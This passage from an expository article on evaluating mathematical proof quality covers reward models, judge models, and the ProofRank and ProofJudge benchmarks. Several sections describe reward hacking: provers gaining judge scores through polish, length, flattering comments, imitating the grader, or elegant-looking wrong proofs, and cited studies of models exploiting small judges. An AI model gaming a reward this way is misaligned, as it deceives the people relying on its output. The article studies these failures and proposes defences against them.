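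The missing part affects which answers the models choose. When they had to pick the accepted answer from several answers to the same question, the full model was right about 7 percentage points more often than the criteria. When exactly one of the two picked correctly, it was the full model about 1.4 times as often as the criteria.

These tasks involve mathematics, but none of them asked anyone which of two valid proofs was more elegant. People who accept an answer on Stack Exchange want help with their own problem, and they may take the first answer that works. For the competition problems, the label measures how closely a solution resembles a reference solution. The task closest to formal proof is predicting which contributions Mathlib accepts, but 94% of the contributions in the scored sample had been accepted, which made the full model's results unstable.

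The gap also depends on how good the criteria are. Algorithms collected and refined them, and no mathematician wrote a list for the study, so an expert's list might capture more. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the rest is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. They tested many other explanations, such as weak judge models and poorly worded criteria, and none fully explained the gap.

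### When a system optimises for predicted preferences

Selecting proofs for high scores can expose flaws in a reward model, just as it does with simpler proxies. Suppose readers usually prefer clear proofs, and the clear proofs in the sample also tend to have polished prose. The reward model might learn the score

$$r = 2 \times \text{clarity} + 1 \times \text{polish}.$$

This could work well on the sample. But a rewrite that adds three points of polish now outscores one that adds one point of clarity, 3 to 2, and polish is much easier to add.

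Researchers have known about this problem for years. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a measure that omits part of what people want can leave them worse off than not optimising at all. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an experiment in 2023 in which a large reward model played the part of the human judges and smaller ones learned to imitate it. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small model liked best, the large model's score for the chosen answer roughly followed

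$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the system's usual answers, and α and β are positive constants. The true score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. It is back where it started at d = α/β, even though the small model's own score has kept improving. The judges in that experiment weren't people and the answers weren't proofs, so the formula shows the kind of failure to look for, but not when a prover would reach it.

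In a more recent study, Spangher and colleagues generated up to 18 answers to each of a set of real prompts, using three language models and six styles of instruction, and added human answers. They then ranked the whole pool twice, once with the full model and once with the stated criteria. On average, the full model's top-ranked answer was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked answer was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. A random choice would average the 50th percentile.

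Choosing answers by the stated criteria seems to sacrifice much of the full model's score, while choosing by the full model sacrifices less of the criteria score. This is partly by design, since the full model takes the criteria scores as input and not the reverse. Nobody judged the generated answers, so both rankings could be wrong, and the team left reinforcement learning to future work. The experiment is therefore an argument against relying on a written list of criteria alone, but it doesn't show that a learned model of mathematicians' preferences would stay reliable during training.

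### Winning readers over without a better proof

Polished writing is an obvious way to get high ratings. Two people examined the texts in each task that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria, and clear writing was one of the most common features they noticed. These texts stated their point early and sounded reasonable. Both qualities are good in a proof, but a language model can add them to a muddled or false argument.

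Familiarity also raises ratings. In one of the studies that Sa and colleagues review, undergraduates gave higher ratings to equations they already knew. Reward models can have a similar bias. Spangher and colleagues built their full model from Llama, Meta's language model, and it gave higher scores to Llama's own answers on mathematics questions, so they had to remove those answers from the experiment. A prover trained with such a reward could improve its score by imitating the style of the model that grades it.

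A source's reputation can affect how mathematicians rate the same proof. Inglis and Aberdein (2020), in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, repeated their study of the Sylvester–Gallai proof with 203 mathematicians and told half of them which book it came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who didn't. Applied mathematicians showed no such effect, perhaps because fewer of them know the book.

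Raters working outside their own field have little to judge except style and reputation. Experts in the field will also fall back on these if they have too little time. A mathematician can check the ten-line proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem in a few minutes, but not a proof of 4,357 lines. In a 2024 experiment on reading comprehension and programming, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes to judge each answer. Training a language model on human approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers but did not make the model better at the tasks.

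A proof has many places where an error can go unnoticed. Mao and colleagues give the example of a machine-written proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The theorem is true, but the proof includes a step that doesn't follow, that a certain angle is a right angle. A hurried reader who already believes the theorem could easily miss it.

### Protecting the ratings

Checking that proofs are valid before asking people which they prefer removes the worst of these risks, and Lean can do the checking when the proofs are formal. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so, as with the competition score, an invalid proof that earns zero can beat a valid one. Converting each valid proof's score r to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−r)) solves this.

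A Lean proof of a theorem may use a different argument from the prose proof that readers judge, so the prose proof needs its own check. A faithful formalisation checks the argument they read. Pistis applied this method to the faulty isosceles proof, and Lean confirmed that the claim about the right angle was false. So far the method works only for Euclidean geometry, and a person or a language model still has to confirm that each formal claim means the same as the original sentence.

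Blinded comparisons keep reputation from influencing the ratings. The organiser hides the source, shuffles the order and shows both proofs in the same format, as Mao and colleagues did. Style is harder to hide without damaging the proof. Removing comments stops a prover from winning with charming prose, but it also removes the kind of explanation that Pólya added to his proof of Carleman's inequality. One compromise is to have some readers compare the full versions and others compare the stripped ones. If a proof wins only when its comments are included, someone should check whether they explain anything.

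A more demanding test is whether readers can use the idea. Recall the two proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n², one by induction and one by writing the sum forwards and backwards. An organiser could give each proof to a different random group and then ask everyone for the value of

$$5 + 8 + 11 + \dots + 302.$$

Readers who understood the reversal can see that there are 100 columns, each adding up to 307, so the answer is half of 30,700, or 15,350. The induction proof doesn't help with this, because it starts from a formula that somebody already knows. If the readers of the reversal proof do much better, that is evidence that the proof taught them something, however the two groups rated what they read. Kinnear and Inglis found almost no correlation between students' aesthetic ratings and their comprehension scores, which is a good reason to measure both.

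The test favours proofs whose ideas work elsewhere, so it could undervalue a neat argument that solves only one problem. It also needs readers who haven't seen the proof before, which makes it far too slow to score every attempt in a training run. But a trainer could use it occasionally on a sample of the proofs that the reward model scores highest. If the predicted scores keep rising while readers stop getting better at the new problems, the prover has probably learned to raise its scores without improving its proofs.

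## Language models as judges of proof quality

People read too slowly to judge proofs in bulk, even when the judgments aren't used for training. Comparing 13 models on 382 problems produces up to 29,796 pairs of proofs, which would take one reader about 2,500 hours at five minutes a pair. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, which is a language model that receives one or two proofs with written instructions and returns a score or a preference.

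A reward model has to learn from a large sample of human preferences, but a judge model usually needs only instructions, which anyone can rewrite to apply a different standard. However, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that prompt design substantially affects how well models check and select proofs, and that further training can reduce this sensitivity.

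### How ProofRank compares proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems with known final answers. Models solve them in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean. ProofRank measures the conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity of each proof. It also measures how varied a model's proofs are and whether the model can use a requested technique.

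To measure conciseness, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument. If p is the original and p̃ the shortened version, both measured in English words, the ratio is

$$C(p) = \frac{|p|}{|\tilde{p}|}.$$

The proof with the lower ratio counts as more concise, unless the two ratios are within 10% of each other, which counts as a tie. Suppose one proof shrinks from 300 words to 200 and another from 600 to 500. Their ratios of original to shortened length are 1.5 and 1.2, so the second counts as more concise although it is twice as long. The comparison deliberately ignores total length because some arguments need more steps than others, but as a result it doesn't penalize a long detour if the author describes it tersely.

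For the other two measures, computational ease and cognitive simplicity, GPT-OSS-120B compares two proofs of the same problem and picks one. Computational ease depends on how long a reader needs to get through the notation and calculation. Cognitive simplicity depends on how obvious the ideas are and how advanced the tools are.

The team turns the results into Bradley–Terry scores, adding a constant γ to the score of the model whose proof comes first. This constant measures position bias, the tendency of judge models to favour a proof because of where it appears. If γ were 0.4, the first of two equally good proofs would win 60% of the time. The published ratings are 400β + 1200, where β is a model's Bradley–Terry score, so a model with a 400-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons.

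### A definition of elegance and how people applied it

ProofRank has no elegance score, but Petrov and colleagues asked people about elegance when they tested the judge. Their instructions describe a highly elegant proof as clean and unified, with an "aha" moment. Such a proof uses a clever trick, a symmetry, an invariant (a quantity that stays the same throughout a process) or a shortcut that avoids heavy calculation. A proof of standard elegance uses the expected method efficiently, and brute force ranks lowest.

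This definition conflicts with cognitive simplicity, since a surprising idea makes a proof more elegant but less simple. For example, one can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² by writing the sum backwards or by routine induction. Writing the sum backwards is probably more elegant, while induction is probably simpler. Rewarding cognitive simplicity would therefore discourage the kind of trick that the annotators were told to admire.

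One of the problems asks how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. A rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction, so every rook has to be the first or last in its row or column. Filling the border meets this condition and uses 4 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096 rooks. Two models proved that no arrangement has more.

The longer proof, at 653 words, pairs each rook inside the border with an empty border square. If the rook is the leftmost in its row, the border square at the left end of that row is empty, and the same goes for the other three directions. Two rooks can't share an empty square, because a row has only one leftmost rook. So the border has at least as many empty squares as there are rooks inside it, and the total number of rooks can't exceed 8,096. The shorter proof, at 526 words, defines several sets of rooks and counts their overlaps.

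Both annotators found the longer proof more verbose, but also more elegant and insightful. They found the shorter one more complex and heavier on calculation, though a reward for brevity would have scored it higher.

The table shows how often people agreed on such comparisons. Identical answers count as 100% agreement, a preference and a tie as 50%, and opposite preferences as 0%. The last column compares ProofRank's automatic measures with the human judgements.

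| Quality | Between authors of the paper | Outside annotator and authors | ProofRank and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| Insightfulness | 87.0% | 81.8% | – |
| Elegance | 89.0% | 72.7% | – |

On computational ease and simplicity, the judge model matches people about as well as they match each other. The authors agreed with each other most on elegance, but much less with the outsider, who had experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The authors had discussed the project together and may share a taste. But the outsider judged only 22 pairs, so three or four opposite verdicts account for the whole drop. The judge model's missing score for elegance matters more, because without it these results don't show whether a judge model can recognise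 elegance.

Computational ease comes closest to substituting for elegance, with a correlation of 0.51. Conciseness was nearly unrelated to the other qualities, perhaps because people couldn't agree on it. Proofs were wordy in different ways, and the annotators noticed different parts. Counting words did even worse, matching their judgements of verbosity only 42.3% of the time.

Petrov and colleagues also tried having the judge score each proof from 0 to 10, which needs far fewer calls than comparing pairs. Agreement with people fell to about 66% on both computational ease and simplicity. The human annotators also tried scoring proofs, on a 0-to-5 scale, but gave up because their scores were too noisy.

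### Differences between models and the price of asking for a style

The table shows six of the 13 models. Higher ratings mean more concise, less calculation and simpler ideas.

| Model | Problems solved | Original length ÷ shortened | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 |
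| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 165 | 1027 | 1169 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 1.98 | 1383 | 1064 | 1098 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs are on average three and a half times as long as they need to be. They often restate the goal, define every step in detail and repeat the result at the end. All the models received the same prompt, which asked for careful explanation of each step, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs are only 1.43 times as long as necessary.

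Qwen3.5-397B solved the fewest problems of the 13 models, but its proofs are among the lightest on calculation. The team's reading suggests that it looks for elegant ideas in geometry where other models resort to coordinates. The models' accuracy rankings correlated only 0.2 to 0.4 with their rankings on the three proof measures, so models that solve more problems don't reliably write better proofs.

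The simplest remedy is to ask for a better style. A mild request for brevity raised the median model's conciseness rating by 634 points but lowered the share of problems it solved by 5.5 percentage points. A stronger request raised the rating by 1,114 points and lowered the share solved by 10.9 percentage points, with a drop of 31.7 for GPT-5.6-Sol. When asked to be brief, models skipped steps that the proof needed. Asking for less calculation gained 250 rating points and lowered the share solved by only 2.3 percentage points.

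The figures for the stronger request probably overstate the harm done by brevity. Its prompt dropped the usual instructions to write a self-contained proof and not to skip calculations, but the program that checked the proofs still penalised skipped calculations.

### Why wrong proofs have to go first

A very short solution to the rook problem fills the border with 8,096 rooks. Any further rook would have to go inside, where it would attack four others, so 8,096 is the maximum.

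The argument is wrong even though its answer is right. It shows that another rook won't fit in this arrangement, but leaves open whether a different arrangement could hold more. It would still do well on all three of ProofRank's measures, since it has no wasted words, no calculation and one easy idea. The judge wouldn't lower its rating for the error either, because its instructions for comparing simplicity are to ignore correctness.

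Petrov and colleagues found that models often write wrong proofs that look elegant when they can't solve a problem. ProofRank therefore compares two proofs only if both are correct and complete. When the team removed this condition, ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases for the five most accurate models and rose in 26 of 32 for the other eight. Step-3.5-Flash, which solves about a third of the problems, rose from 1151 to 1477 on computational ease and took first place. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 1609 to 1233.

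In Lean, the kernel enforces this condition. For proofs in prose, ProofRank has to rely on GPT-OSS-120B again, first to check the final answer and then to look for missing steps. On a sample of 200 solutions, this filter was right 93.5% of the time, and 10 of its 13 mistakes were accepting a proof that lacked an important step. Such mistakes do little harm to a benchmark but would be a serious weakness in training, because leaving out a hard step can improve all three scores.

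### ProofJudge and the reviewers of Mathlib

Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, tests whether a judge model can anticipate the verdicts of Mathlib's reviewers. The judge can run commands to search the library as it stood when the author proposed the change, with at most 20 such calls per proof. It then gives scores from 1 to 10 on five dimensions:

- library leverage, or whether the proof uses what Mathlib already has
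- automation fit
- structural clarity
- statement quality
- Mathlib conventions.

A program combines the five into a weighted score. The test set contains 218 pairs, each with the first and final versions of a declaration from a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers discuss before accepting. The judge scores each version separately, without being told that there is another, and succeeds if the accepted version gets the higher score. Caldwell ran every judge three times.

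| Judge | Accepted version scored higher | 95% confidence interval | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | 73.6–88.2% | $1.392 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 69.3–81.2% | $0.186 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | 63.4–77.3% | $0.140 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | 60.2–77.8% | $0.126 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | 60.6–77.1% | $0.136 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | 56.0–71.6% | $0.029 |

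Pull request 11640 shows a judge at its best. The theorem is that if f is a closed map, meaning a function that sends every closed set to a closed set, then restricting f to the points it sends into a chosen set s gives a closed map into s. The argument is short. A closed set of the remaining points has the form C ∩ f⁻¹(s), where C is closed, and f sends it to f(C) ∩ s, which is closed in s because f(C) is closed.

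The author's first version built a proof of this, although Mathlib already had the result. The accepted version is one line:

```lean
H.restrictPreimage s
```

Here `H` is the assumption that f is closed. In every run, all six judges searched the library, found the existing declaration, quoted it and marked the first version down for library leverage. A program that only reads the script could hardly have done this, because it would have to recognise that two differently written pieces of Lean mean the same thing.

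Most verdicts were much less steady. When Caldwell ran a judge again on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed, compared with the half that would change if each verdict were a coin toss. In one comparison of two versions of the system, the difference was highly significant in one run (p = 0.006) and not significant in another (p = 0.34).

Whether repeating the judgement would help depends on the source of the noise. Suppose two judges both favour the accepted version 70% of the time, but one has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, while the other always gets the same 40% of pairs right and guesses on the rest.

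| | 70% on every pair | Certain on some, guessing on others |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted version scored higher | 70% | 70% |
| Verdicts that change on a second run | 42% | 30% |
| Right after a majority vote of three runs | 78% | 70% |

Three runs cost three times as much as one, and they improve only the first judge. Caldwell has published the records of his runs, so anyone could check which case is closer to the truth.

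### What an accepted revision establishes

The accepted version of a proof is good evidence of what Mathlib's maintainers want, because they were judging real contributions to their own library. Both versions of the proof come from the same pull request, which avoids most of the problems with comparing proofs of unrelated theorems.

It is weaker evidence that the accepted proof is more elegant. The one-line proof about closed maps is the right choice for the library, but it contains no argument, and a reader who wants to know why the theorem holds would learn more from the version the reviewers sent back. A final version can also differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the proof, such as a more general statement or a new name. Two of the five dimensions, statement quality and Mathlib conventions, mostly concern such changes.

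There are also reasons to be cautious about the 80.8%. Caldwell used Claude Sonnet 5 to pick out pull requests with significant differences between the two versions, and the same model then scored highest as a judge. It may have had an advantage on pairs whose differences it had already noticed. The accepted versions are in a public library, so any of the judges may have seen them in training.

Caldwell compares his judges with guessing, which gets 50%. The most useful addition would be a comparison with a program that always prefers the shorter version. That program would have got pull request 11640 right. If it also got 65% or 70% of the other pairs right, most of these judges would add very little.

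### A rubric in place of a single measure

*Proof-Refactor* evaluates its system with a judge model and a detailed rubric, and reports length only as a secondary measure. The concern is that counting lemmas invites fake modularity, and that a length score rewards golfing where a reader needs explanation.

The rubric has five parts, each with three scores from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the average of all 15. Structure measures whether the main theorem reads like an outline and whether the proof is divided sensibly among the helpers. Signature quality measures whether the helpers' statements are natural, general and free of unnecessary assumptions. Under tactic quality, automation is acceptable for routine steps but not where it hides the main idea. The remaining parts are reuse and human readability. The judge is instructed not to reward shortness or the number of lemmas by itself.

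A problem from the 1968 Putnam contest shows what the rubric is meant to detect. The task is to prove that there is no sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers such that every compact set of rationals is contained in some Kₙ. A set is compact here if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.

Suppose there were such a sequence. No Kₙ can contain all the rationals in an interval, because some sequence of them converges to an irrational number. So for each n there is a rational qₙ outside Kₙ but within 1/(n + 1) of 0. The numbers qₙ converge to 0, so together with 0 they form a compact set. But this set doesn't lie inside any Kₙ, since qₙ is not in Kₙ.

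The original Lean proof takes 86 lines and has this argument inside a long proof that the final set is compact. A competing tool mostly copied the compactness proof into a lemma about sets of exactly this form and ended with 84 lines. *Proof-Refactor* produced 52 lines and two lemmas that could be useful elsewhere. One is that every non-empty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The other is that a sequence converges to x if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of x. Scoring by the number of lemmas would give the copied lemma the same credit as either of these.

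Both tools used the same version of Claude, and the judge scored their results on 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam contest and 96 from PutnamBench.

| | Putnam 2025, competing tool | Putnam 2025, *Proof-Refactor* | PutnamBench, competing tool | PutnamBench, *Proof-Refactor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.01 | 4.31 | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Signature quality | 3.76 | 4.28 | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Tactic quality | 4.04 | 4.22 | 3.97 | 4.19 |
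| Reuse | 4.00 | 4.29 | 3.84 | 4.24 |
| Human readability | 3.99 | 4.26 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Average | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.19 |

The gains are consistent, but the judging wasn't blind. The rubric names the two methods, `benchmark_refactor` and `proof_refactor_pipeline`, so the judge could probably tell which was the new system. The rubric also rewards general, natural helper statements, and one of the system's four stages is designed to produce them.

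A human review of 28 problems offers some reassurance, since the human and judge verdicts on which tool did better matched for 21 of them (75%). With so few problems, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 85%. The review used the same rubric, so it tests whether the judge applies the rubric as a person would, not whether the rubric describes a good proof.

The average also hides how often the system does worse. In a further experiment on a subset of the problems, its results scored higher in 39.1% of cases and lower in 52.2%, although the average was still 0.31 points higher. A few large improvements apparently outweighed a larger number of small losses. (The paper describes this as a comparison with the original proofs, but the gains it lists for the five parts match those over the competing tool on PutnamBench.)

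### From evaluating to training

Caldwell suggests, as future work, using ProofJudge's scores as a reward so that models learn to write proofs that Mathlib's reviewers would welcome. A judge good enough to rank models or tools may still be a bad reward.

One problem with using a language model judge as a training reward is noise, because the reward consists of single verdicts. A rating in ProofRank combines hundreds of comparisons, so individual mistakes largely cancel out. Petrov and colleagues give an example of two solutions so alike that both annotators called them a tie, but the judge rated one as heavier on calculation, most likely because it had numbered steps and a longer layout. They regard such mistakes as harmless in a benchmark and advise against reading anything into single verdicts.

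GRPO amplifies the noise in a judge's scores. When all 32 attempts at a theorem are valid and equally good, Lean's one-or-zero reward is the same for each, so the model doesn't change. A noisy judge gives them slightly different scores, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which makes the differences as large as those between proofs of different quality. Training then pushes the model towards some attempts and away from others at random. Over many theorems these updates should roughly cancel, but they waste a lot of computing. Averaging several scores for each proof would reduce the noise, but at Claude Sonnet 5's price of about 70 cents a score, judging 32 attempts even once costs about $22.

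The other reason is bias, which doesn't cancel. If a judge gives every proof an extra half point for confident prose, every group of attempts pushes the model in that direction. Petrov and colleagues cite studies of three common biases in judge models:

| Bias | What the judge favours | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A proof because it comes first or second | Judge each pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie |
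| Verbosity | Longer answers | Compare proofs of similar length, or limit length separately |
| Self-preference | Its own answers | Use a judge from a different family of models |

Language models do not always favor their own proofs when judging. In ProofRank, GPT-OSS-120B rated its own proofs among the least simple. It rated proofs from OpenAI's newer models well, which may be because those proofs were better or because the judge, also from OpenAI, favors related models.

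*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls exploiting writing style, particularly length, the most common way for models to raise a learned reward without improving. Answers get longer during training, and their scores rise whether or not they are more helpful or accurate. A judge that gives detailed proofs higher scores might therefore encourage adding useless claims, whereas ProofOptimizer's length reward favours deleting even a useful one. A judge of Lean proofs can also read comments, which token counts leave out, so a model could raise its score by adding comments that praise the structure of a muddled proof.

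In recent experiments outside formal proof, models trained against a judge learned to exploit it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against small judges eventually earned very high scores from them, while a stronger judge's scores for the same models fell. The stronger judge's scores still fell, but less, when the training judge reasoned before answering. In mathematics, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that judges without special training are easy to exploit as rewards, and that the answers that fool them are ordinary wrong solutions.

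The nearest thing to such training on proofs is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which uses a judge's feedback to train a model that writes proofs in prose. The judge checks for errors and gaps, not elegance. As the model improves, the developers use more compute to check its hardest proofs, then use the results to train a better judge. Updating the judge would be sensible for elegance too, since a fixed judge would fall behind. But the method works because extra checking can settle whether a step is valid, and it is much less clear that a model could settle which of two valid proofs is more elegant by thinking for longer.

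*DeepSeekMath-V2* also treats the effort needed to find genuine problems in a proof as a proxy for the proof's quality. That makes sense for rigour, since a careful proof has few problems to find. It could be a misleading measure of clarity, because errors are also hard to find in a proof that nobody can follow.

A trainer who goes ahead anyway could also score the proofs with a second, stronger judge that isn't used in training, as in the experiment with small judges. If the first judge's scores rise while the second's fall, the model is learning to raise the first judge's scores without writing better proofs. The test fails when both judges have the same weakness. For example, if both give higher scores to long explanations, their scores will rise together as the proofs get worse, and only a human reader would notice.
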